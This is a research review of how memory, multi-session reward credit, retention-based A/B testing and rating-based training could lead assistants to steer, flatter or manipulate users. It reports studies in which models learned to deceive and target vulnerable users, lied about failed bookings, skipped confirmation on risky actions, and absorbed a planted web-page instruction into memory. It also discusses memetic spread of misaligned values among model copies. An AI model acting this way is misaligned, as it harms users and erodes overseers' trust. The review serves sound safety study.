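On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the other method at first and much better afterwards. If a success counts as 1 and each extra attempt multiplies its value by 0.6, LaMer scores about 0.60 on MineSweeper and the other method about 0.54. The agent gave up some early success because the training formula made that worthwhile.

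On MineSweeper, agents that kept only their reflections succeeded within three attempts 80.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only a record of their moves. A discount factor of 0.6 worked well for Sokoban and Webshop, but 0.9 worked better for MineSweeper.

ORBIT, the method in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, has a simpler reward rule. The agent plays three episodes of a game, and the number of successes, from 0 to 3, is the reward for everything it did in all three. Later successes are not discounted. The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack.

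The researchers then tested the agent on two games it had never played. With Qwen3-8B, the success rate in the third episode was 55% in a maze and 59% in the code-breaking game Mastermind, compared with 45% and 21% for a version trained on single episodes. The habit of using early episodes to learn therefore carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

In both methods, the agent repeats one task. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a series of different tasks in one environment, which is more like an assistant's work for one person. Between tasks, the agent rewrites a short note about the environment. The method credits each task attempt with the average of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks. If the rewards in a series of four are 0, 1, 1 and 1, the first attempt gets 0.75 despite having failed. The only direct reward for the note is a small one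 for correct format, so nearly all its credit comes from the tasks that follow.

One of their environments is a frozen lake with holes in the ice, where the agent moves by pressing A, B, C or D without knowing which letter means which direction. The letters keep their meanings throughout a series of tasks, so it helps if the agent records them in its notes. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. In early trials with this game, summing all the rewards, as ORBIT does, had not worked.

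The team also trained Qwen3.6-27B to find hidden equations, control simulated systems and choose efficient routes across a grid. The trained model closely matched Qwen3.8-Max on these tasks and clearly beat Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size.

### No users in the training tasks

These tasks are mostly games, tool use and question answering, and none involves a real user whose preferences can change. The agent's play doesn't change where the mines are, and its messages can't make falling through a hole in the ice count as a success. Giving up reward early can therefore improve later results only by giving the agent information, which is the harmless way for one conversation to improve the next.

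The formulas themselves don't make that distinction. Consider the earlier example in which a plain answer scores 0.7 in both conversations, while an awkward steering answer scores 0.6 and then 0.9:

| Rule for crediting the first answer | Plain | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| LaMer, with γ = 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| ORBIT | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Connect the Dots | 0.70 | 0.75 |

All three rules would favour steering if a developer applied them to ratings from a returning user.

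It is unclear whether a model trained only on such games would treat people differently. Chen and colleagues ask whether the skill could carry over to a personal assistant that learns about one user and serves that user better over time, but they don't test it. The hopeful view is that the games teach only information-gathering, since they reward nothing else. More worryingly, the model might learn something broader, such as accepting a worse result now whenever that improves its later prospects. ORBIT's success on new games shows that some part of the habit generalizes, but the experiments don't show which part would appear in conversations with people.

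### The methods compared

The last column assumes the published setup unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Source of memory | Span of credit | Could training reward steering a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHI | Real users' chats with ChatGPT | One response | No. In a loop with its own users, it could reinforce changes without crediting the answers that caused them |
| *PersonaMem-v2*, full history | Chats written by GPT-5 | One answer | No |
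| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Participants' ChatGPT profiles and recent events | One response, if someone trains with it | No |
| *DeltaMem* | The model's own notes | One session, scored against a reference | Only if the reference favours notes that steer |
| Memory-R1 | The model's own notes on fixed dialogues | From one edit to a later answer | No, but yes with ratings from live users |
| Mem-α | The model's own notes on fixed histories | From the final answers to every edit | No, but yes with ratings from live users |
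| *PersonaMem-v2*, written memory | The model's own notes on chats by GPT-5 | From the final answer to eight updates | No, but yes with ratings from live users |
| Memory-R2 | The model's own notes on fixed dialogues | One session, and from the final memory back to each session | No, and hard to adapt to ratings |
| LaMer | The agent's own attempts and reflections | Up to three attempts, with a discount | No user to steer, but yes with returning users |
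| ORBIT | The agent's own attempts | Three episodes, all counted equally | No user to steer, but yes with returning users |
| Connect the Dots | The agent's own notes | The current task and all later ones | No user to steer, but yes with returning users |

### What companies haven't made public

It isn't publicly known which of these methods, if any, resembles the training of a commercial assistant. OpenAI's memory evaluations measure recall and whether the model follows preferences, but a company can test for something without rewarding it in training. The public descriptions of memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini explain what the products store and how users can delete it, but not how the companies train a model to decide what to save.

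The missing details determine whether training rewards carry-over. Outsiders would need to know whether any training score combines several conversations with the same person, and whether that score comes from known answers, a grader or the person's own ratings. They would also need to know whether the reward for a useful memory is also used to train the reply that the user saw. A company could train its assistant's replies one at a time and still train the assistant's memory on later results, so a statement that it scores single conversations would not rule out a reward for carry-over.

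## Can product testing or the memory store itself select for lasting influence?

A company that scores every reply separately in training can still select for lasting influence on users if it compares versions of its assistant by how many people come back and releases the winner. Selection can also happen inside the memory store, where notes that the system often retrieves and rewrites come to shape more of the assistant's behaviour. Neither process requires a training score that spans several conversations. There is good evidence that companies track return rates and have used them to compare versions, but the case for selection among notes so far rests mostly on argument.

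### A four-week test

Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant on single replies, using slightly different data. By accident, one version tends to end talks about personal problems by asking the user to report back to it before speaking to anyone else. New users find this a little pushy at first but get used to it. The company gives each version to 1,000 new users and counts how many are still active. In this invented example, the plain version keeps 80% of its remaining users each week. The other keeps 76% in the first week, then 80%, 84% and 88% in the next three as the habit forms.

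| Still active after | Plain version | Version that builds reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 800 | 760 |
| 2 weeks | 640 | 608 |
| 3 weeks | 512 | 511 |
| 4 weeks | 410 | 449 |

A company that ended the test after two weeks would release the plain version, and one that waited four weeks would release the other. No training update rewarded a reply for bringing a user back. That reward comes from the people who pick the winning version, and if they build the next candidates from that version, the habit stays in the product. This is an outer loop like the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, except that managers do the selecting. The length of the test sets the horizon, so influence that takes three months to show results can't affect a one-month comparison.

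Because the company assigns users at random, the test shows that the second version caused the extra returns, but it can't show why. An assistant that got steadily better at helping with people's projects could produce the same numbers.

Selection of this kind is also weak compared with training. Choosing one of eight candidates supplies at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), which is enough to keep a habit that one candidate in eight already has but far too little to build an elaborate strategy from nothing. Product testing should therefore mostly amplify tendencies that training happened to produce.

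### Chai's retention experiments

An early published example comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot produce four replies at each turn and used a reward model to choose one. They trained the reward model on what users did next, such as whether users kept talking or pressed the button for a different reply. It predicted users' behavior only a message or two ahead, and its scores never changed the chatbot's weights.

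The team then gave separate groups of new users different versions for thirty days. Their measure of retention was the share of users who were active on a given day after their first conversation. Compared with the same chatbot without a reward model, the results were:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
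| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points. The version that produced the longest conversations had the lowest retention of the three, so a company that selects for conversation length could release a different product from one that selects for retention.

The advantage in retention also grew over the thirty days, but a small, constant daily advantage could produce that growth without any influence building up. If two chatbots start with the same number of users, and one keeps 95% of them from each day to the next while the other keeps 96%, the second will have about 1% more users after one day and 37% more after thirty, even if no user has changed. The experiment shows that choosing replies by their immediate effect can raise the share of users who return a month later, but it gives no information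 about whether those users had become more dependent.

Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall metric that commercial entities often aim to optimize. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, concedes that retention may not match what a developer cares about. It adds a measure of time spent per user, modeled as αt^γ, where t is the time since the test began, α sets the starting level and γ determines how quickly engagement fades. Comparing two versions on γ shows which one loses its users' attention more slowly, which is close to a direct measure of lasting hold, whatever the reason for it.

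### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case at a large company is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

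Part of the cause was ordinary training on single replies. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So the model could learn to flatter users without being rewarded for any later effect of the flattery.

Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by assigning different users to each. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", among other things, but doesn't specify which patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, gives more detail based on interviews with over 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many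 candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B tests preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

An OpenAI team that tries out new models by hand thought HH felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the team's impression against good test results. OpenAI says it went ahead because the people in the test had responded well, and calls this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that the company gave more weight to performance metrics. Return rates were among the results in HH's favour, but neither account shows how much they counted compared with ratings and preferences,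 so it would go too far to say that they decided the release.

The episode supports the conclusion that a version can do well on return rates while giving worse advice, and that a company can release it partly because of such numbers. It doesn't establish that HH won because its influence built up over time. OpenAI hasn't published the length of the test or the weekly return rates, and people may have come back simply because they enjoyed each conversation.

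The rollback also shows that when a company selects whole versions of a model, an unwanted habit can survive because it comes with useful abilities. OpenAI went back to its March model, although Altman admitted that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that the March model had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

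The April update also included improvements to memory, though memory's role in the sycophancy is unclear. OpenAI said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Researchers have since tested this directly.

### Selecting the training recipe

Companies use A/B test results to decide how to train the next model as well as to choose between finished ones, which makes the low information content of a test less reassuring. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on a method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". The method used head-to-head comparisons between responses, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day.

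People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But those versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. They also raised the number of daily users, which staff could follow on internal dashboards, and one person called the rise "a 'wow' bump". This success led engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, even though some colleagues had warned earlier that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

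Each comparison asked which of two responses a user liked better at that moment, so the training signal reflected only immediate preferences. People chose to keep using it after daily use rose. One such decision affects what millions of later comparisons push the model towards, so a few rounds of human selection can redirect a much stronger optimization process. This can encourage dependence even if the people involved don't intend it and are only repeating what worked.

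After the April update, OpenAI still faced pressure to repeat it. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less agreeable, and many users complained that it was cold. By October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to the report that Low reproduces, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to put more emphasis on personalization. OpenAI says that by then it had adjusted its training so that user feedback couldn't have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety testing.

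### What companies say they optimize for

OpenAI has repeatedly said that it doesn't try to maximize the time people spend with ChatGPT. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts more weight on whether users did what they came for, and notes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." *Our approach to the Model Spec*, about OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, describes a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

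None of these statements rules out selecting for return visits. In the August 2025 post, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Regular return often does show this, but someone who stops asking friends for advice will also come back daily, and may spend only two minutes each time. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The study shows why frequent use is a poor measure of benefit, but not that ChatGPT harmed these people, since unhappy people may simply use it more.

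Anthropic is more sceptical of the metric. *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertising would give the company an incentive to optimize for how long people use Claude and how often they return, neither of which necessarily reflects how helpful Claude is. The article is an argument against showing ads, and it doesn't disclose whether Anthropic looks at return rates when it compares versions of Claude.

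Replacing short-term ratings with longer-term ones wouldn't solve the problem either. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that people later regret, but as the earlier examples of longer horizons showed, it can also reward an assistant for making people easier to satisfy. A developer would need a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on how attached the user has become.

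### How notes could spread without training

In a memory store, the candidates for selection are notes. Let q be the chance that a given note is in the input of a chat, c the chance that the model then saves another note to the same effect, and d the chance that the note disappears. On average, the number of such notes changes in each chat by a factor of

1 + qc − d.

Suppose c is 0.1 and d is 0.02. A note about a three-hour commute is relevant to perhaps one chat in twenty, so its factor is 0.985 and notes like it gradually disappear. A note saying "User wants the assistant's opinion before deciding anything" is relevant to every request for advice. If it is in the input half the time, its factor is 1.03, and after a hundred chats there would be about nineteen times as many notes like it. A real system merges duplicates and limits the size of the store, so the growth would soon stop. By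 then, though, the note about wanting the assistant's opinion would have displaced the one about the commute, even though the model's weights had not changed and no one had rewarded anything.

This process favours notes that are easy to retrieve and rewrite. Those notes don't necessarily steer the user, but they can. Users who look through their saved notes are probably quicker to delete "User ignores warnings" than "User has excellent judgment", so the description that remains could become too flattering. Someone who relies more on the assistant will also chat with it more, so notes about that reliance will have more chances to be rewritten. These are deductions from how the products work, and the numbers in the example are invented.

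### From new beliefs to "memetic spread"

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Herd (2025) argued that stored beliefs can change what an AI agent in effect aims for without any retraining. Most of what an agent learns is harmless, such as which folder the reports belong in. But an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that AI systems are people too, and save that belief. Its values would be the same as before, but it would apply them very differently. Herd compared this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

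An agent that keeps reflecting on its notes might also move towards more consistent goals. Herd thinks the result is hard to predict and could be good or bad. The evidence in the post was anecdotal. Some ChatGPT users had reported a persona, often called Nova, that said it was self-aware and wanted to survive, and people speculated that the memory feature helped it persist. Herd had not tried to reproduce these reports, and suggested testing agents with memory in simple text-based worlds. In the comments, another writer went further, calling this one of the main reasons most current alignment work will fail on future systems. Herd disagreed, replying that aligning the language model still matters because it is the core of such an agent, though current work probably leaves a gap.

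A later argument on LessWrong extends the idea to many copies of a model that share a long-term memory. It describes the "memetic spread" of misaligned values (ones the developers didn't intend) from copy to copy through notes, much as ideas spread between people. Suppose a model does what its developers want almost all the time, but in rare situations comes to object to how the company treats AI systems. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it saves a note that makes later copies more likely to share the objection. Those copies write further notes, and the objection becomes common.

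The argument focuses on values that concern long-term influence because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on, unlike a copy that cares only about today's task. Tests before release could easily miss the problem because these values are rare at that stage and testers can't readily recreate a memory built up over months of real work. The writer who made this argument calls the risk speculative and says there were no clear concrete examples of it.

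### The dispute over timescales

The main objection in the comments is that the danger depends on the timescale over which memories are selected, not on whether an agent's work continues between sessions. Longer timescales allow fewer rounds of selection. Selecting notes for how much they help with six-month projects allows two rounds a year, while selecting them for whether the next chat uses them allows about a thousand for a person who chats three times a day. Notes that spread quickly should therefore crowd out notes that serve a long-term plan. On this view, the danger depends roughly on the strength of selection multiplied by the length of time it covers, and there is no strong reason to expect that combined value to be higher after release than during training.

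The same critic doubts that text can influence a model with fixed weights strongly enough. The critic expects that it would be very hard, even with a deliberate search, to find a note that turns a current model into a consistent schemer. Notes are more likely to spread faults that developers have already seen in training, such as careless work or gaming a test. The critic makes an exception for future memories that aren't text, because it is hard to predict anything about them.

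The argument's proponent replies that almost nothing a model does in a training exercise matters once the exercise is over. After release, its work stays in the world and later copies can affect it, so thinking about the long term comes more naturally. The proponent agrees that careful training lowers the risk, but still thinks it is at least as large as the risk of scheming that begins in training. Another commenter adds that many copies could run in parallel and develop separately, so one might go wrong and then influence the others.

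The critic seems to be right about elaborate, patient schemes, but the objection gives little reassurance about the steering of users. A note can make an assistant more agreeable, or quicker to decide things for someone, without any plan behind it. Such a note affects the next chat, where selection is fastest. Notes can also strongly influence this kind of behaviour, as the planted preferences in *Remembered as Brief* showed.

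That experiment began with the note already in place. To show that a tendency can spread, researchers would have to start with a rare one, let a model with fixed weights write and retrieve its own notes over many sessions, and show that the tendency becomes common. No public experiment appears to have done this with values like those in the LessWrong argument.

Companies may also unintentionally select among memories through their product tests. A company can compare two sets of rules for saving, merging and retrieving memories by how often users return, just as it compares two models. If one set keeps more notes that encourage reliance, and those notes bring people back, that set will win the test even if no one at the company reads the notes.

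## What do experiments show about memory and the steering of users?

Experiments show that saved memories change an assistant's answers, often by making them more agreeable. They also show that training on simulated users' ratings can teach a model to manipulate people whose background marks them as easy to influence. There is much less evidence on whether influence builds up over weeks. These are separate questions, because a saved memory can make an assistant more flattering even if training never rewarded it for exploiting memories, and an assistant that does exploit them may have no more influence in the tenth week than in the first. None of the studies below trained a model on people it remembered and then checked whether it had learned to accept lower ratings now for higher ones later.

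### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 US college students a chatbot to use for two weeks for anything they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the person asking had behaved badly. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made that judgment, and it matched the majority of three human labellers 81.5% of the time.

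Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations in its input, or with a memory profile that condensed those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no history | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
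| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In three models the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, although it can't have contained more information about the student. This is probably because the researchers supplied each profile with an instruction to personalize the answer. They didn't test the profile without the instruction, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from each.

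Other results suggest that the models weren't tailoring their flattery to the individual. In the two models where the researchers could check, a better understanding of the student's personality made no significant difference. Filling the input with unrelated conversations that contained nothing about any user raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three models. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

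Political mirroring depended on how well the model could guess the student's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the history did not by itself change the ratings significantly. But when a student said the model had guessed their politics very accurately, the rating was a quarter to half a point higher than when the model couldn't guess. An assistant may therefore need to learn something about a person to echo their politics, even if it can flatter them without any memory of them.

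The commercial memory features weren't available for this kind of testing, so the profiles only approximate what ChatGPT or Gemini would store. The students might also have had different conversations with a different chatbot.

### Tests designed to make memory fail

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for bad cases. They paired lists of memories with 200 questions that should get the same answer whoever asks them. The memories revealed things like the user's profession, ideology or sense of identity. A judge model scored how much the memories had distorted each answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2.

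The researchers used an automated search to find the pairs most likely to cause failures, and a model failed a pair if even one of its three answers was bad. These figures therefore don't mean that assistants flatter people in nearly every chat. If the three answers fail independently, GPT-5.2's 59% could correspond to a failure rate as low as 26% per answer.

The memories themselves cause much of the problem, since failures fell substantially when the researchers removed them. In another test, they let a memory into the input only if it was similar enough to the question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 60% cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But the filter also discarded memories that users wanted the assistant to keep, and the models' rate of failing to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

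The planted preferences in *Remembered as Brief* show what a single note can do. A user asks for a summary of a web page that includes a line written for AI assistants. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always saved this line as the user's own preference, typically for short answers without warnings. The models later faced 20 choices that depend on a person's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. This table gives the share of answers that picked an option without explaining the trade-off:

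| Model | User had asked for short, simple answers | Web page had planted the preference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

With neutral memories, every model did this in at most 3% of answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted line, and GPT-6 Luna never saved the part about warnings, so a model doesn't have to accept such a note.

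The notes also affected safety advice. When a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asked where to put the generator out of the rain, Gemini's whole answer was "Under an eave or awning." Without the planted note, it began by warning against running the generator in the garage, where the fumes can kill. Across all five models, memories about the user made an answer 14 percentage points more likely to omit something critical. Much of this effect came from shorter answers, since the increase was only 3 points when the researchers compared answers of equal length.

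It isn't clear how much harm this would do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan based on the reply, 20–23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whatever the memory contained. A person who knows less than GPT-6 Luna might not fill the gaps in the reply as well. The test also used only five inexpensive models, and no subject experts checked the scenarios.

### When a note covers more than the user meant

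In that experiment, an outsider had supplied the note. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 wrote their own notes after ordinary conversations. In one test, a user describes something painful, such as losing a pet, asks for kindness instead of advice, and mentions a hobby in which criticism hurts. The model saves a note, then in a new session compares two poems and learns that the user wrote the weaker one.

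With the note, all five Claude models chose the user's poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 5 chose it 84% of the time, up from 52.5% without the note. Four of the five also missed more errors in the user's mathematics. Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed 29.3% of incorrect solutions, up from 22%.

Notes from earlier conversations can make a model too critical as well as too flattering, depending on what those conversations suggested. Other users described a setback, such as a failed exam, that happened because someone had reassured them instead of correcting them. With notes from those conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. When the user had written the better poem, Opus 4.7 chose it 24% of the time instead of 55%.

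Liang and colleagues describe the mistake in terms of scope: a user's request is applied to situations where it doesn't make sense. If a user grieving for a pet asks for kindness, the request might make sense only in that conversation. If the model then writes a note saying "be gentle when giving feedback", the note also covers exam answers and business plans, so the error happens when the model writes it. If the note keeps the original limits but the model applies it more widely anyway, the error happens when the model reads it.

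To tell the two apart, the researchers compared notes with raw transcripts, which can't broaden what the user said. Users had told a coding agent not to keep asking for confirmation during small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent later handled simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 almost never took a risky action without checking. Transcripts raised the rate to 10–60%, and notes raised it to 35–81%. On tasks with a single action, notes had 4 to 20 times the effect of transcripts. Condensing a conversation into notes therefore made the problem worse, but the models also over-applied the user's instruction when they had the full transcript.

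These experiments show that notes can strongly change what an assistant does for a user. But nobody had trained the models to benefit from the notes, and the tests provide no evidence that a model wrote a note to make its later work easier.

### What training on users' ratings can teach

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can teach a model to exploit what it knows about someone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to these users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Companies use similar signals. OpenAI, for example, added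 thumbs ratings as a reward in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating:

| Setting | Length | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | One turn | To encourage the urge |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Two turns | To lie that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
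| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Two turns | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user tries it |
| A user asks a political question | One turn | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. At first, the researchers had every user give feedback that rewarded harm. That is unrealistic, especially for the conversations about harmful urges, since many people would prefer an honest answer. So in a further test, only some of the users rewarded harm, and the researchers described those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and gave sensible ratings.

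Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It could get the highest score only by telling the groups apart, because encouraging harmful urges in everyone would have lost it good ratings from the other 98%, while treating everyone well would have missed some from the vulnerable 2%. This could work even if no user was described as gullible, because the model could learn to use other differences between the groups.

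### Fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues expected to prevent most of this, and were surprised by how hard it was. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour even when these made up 75% of the data. It did score better on standard safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem was solved.

Another approach used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, but sometimes changed the form of the manipulation. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had gone through, but the model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather. The filter had trouble identifying this question as harmful, and a real user might too.

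Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the damage as well. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored no differently from the original. This makes sense, because the tests contained few or none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. To detect the behaviour, a developer would have to look at conversations with the kinds of users the model had learned to target.

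The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning sign either. When the researchers had it reason before replying to vulnerable users, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for them, sometimes while openly planning to deceive them. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama. All of these models are far weaker than current assistants. The more recent *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how researchers design the training environment. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines how to measure and detect manipulation that targets vulnerable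 users. Neither paper establishes how a leading assistant would behave after months of training on real users' ratings.

### Targeting someone is not the same as investing in them

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and each began from a description the researchers had prepared, so nothing the model said could make a user more gullible in a later conversation. The study therefore shows that training can teach a model to recognize a vulnerable person and exploit them immediately, but it doesn't show a model making someone vulnerable in order to benefit later.

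The smoking setting comes closest to that. The first reply influences whether the user tries smoking, and a user who enjoys it gives better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to influence what a user did because this led to better ratings later. But both turns belonged to the same episode, so training credited the first reply for the second reply's rating in the ordinary way.

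Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method, which they don't consider good enough at optimizing over several steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn with a better method.

Memory could still make this kind of immediate targeting easier. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the background that identified a user as vulnerable. In a real assistant, a saved note could do the same, like the one in the donated ChatGPT histories recording that a user "relies heavily" on its advice. Myopic training wouldn't prevent such targeting, since the reward is immediate.

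### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

Studying how an assistant affects people over time is harder than testing its answers. Li and colleagues point out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both. Random assignment helps separate these explanations.

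In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study with 1,364 US adults. One group discussed personal problems with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Others used a neutral version or one that challenged their views, and a control group used no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

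People who used the sycophantic version came closer than the neutral group to ranking the AI equally with friends and family as a source of advice. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small. The groups didn't differ in emotional well-being. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is consistent with other studies of similar length, including *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

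The assistant kept no record of earlier conversations, so any lasting effect was in the user's mind. In the earlier notation, u_k could change but n_k stayed empty.

The evidence that influence kept growing is weaker. The shift in where people wanted to go for advice appeared early and then persisted. People found the sycophantic conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but neither measure rose over the three weeks. Only the feeling that the AI understood them increased, and it also increased with the neutral version, though less steeply.

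People liked the sycophantic version from the beginning, which matters for what training would reward. If sycophancy earned good ratings mainly through its later effects, ratings should have started low and risen as people came to depend on the assistant. In a separate test, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These results fit the earlier example of a steering answer that already scores well today and whose later effects are only a by-product.

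The study doesn't rule out slower changes, since three weeks is short compared with the years someone might use an assistant. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) provides some evidence that effects can accumulate. It reports that manipulative answers still affected users' behaviour a week later, and that users recovered less after repeated exposure. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. But the link between repetition and recovery is a correlation, and it concerns deliberately manipulative answers rather than an assistant's ordinary ones.

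The three-week effects were not concentrated among people who had weaker social ties, were more agreeable, or already trusted AI advice more. The simulated experiments show that a model can learn to single out a few people, but mild sycophancy towards everyone may also be enough to change how people feel about their friends.

### A sales agent that remembers what persuades each customer

An assistant's influence could also build up over time as it learns how to persuade someone better. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to do this. It sells car insurance to 60 invented customers, who renew their policies every year over a simulated decade. Their circumstances change during that time. For instance, a customer who has an accident wants more cover, and one who loses a job becomes more sensitive to price.

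The system keeps four kinds of memory about each customer, without changing the language model's weights: what happened in past conversations, how trusting and ready to buy the customer seems, which persuasion strategies have worked, and how earlier negotiations went. It also builds a library of successful arguments. For each turn in the earlier conversations, the model writes three replies, and GPT-5 picks the most persuasive one and explains why it works. The system saves both. In later conversations, it retrieves the eight explanations most relevant to the current message and adds them to the model's input.

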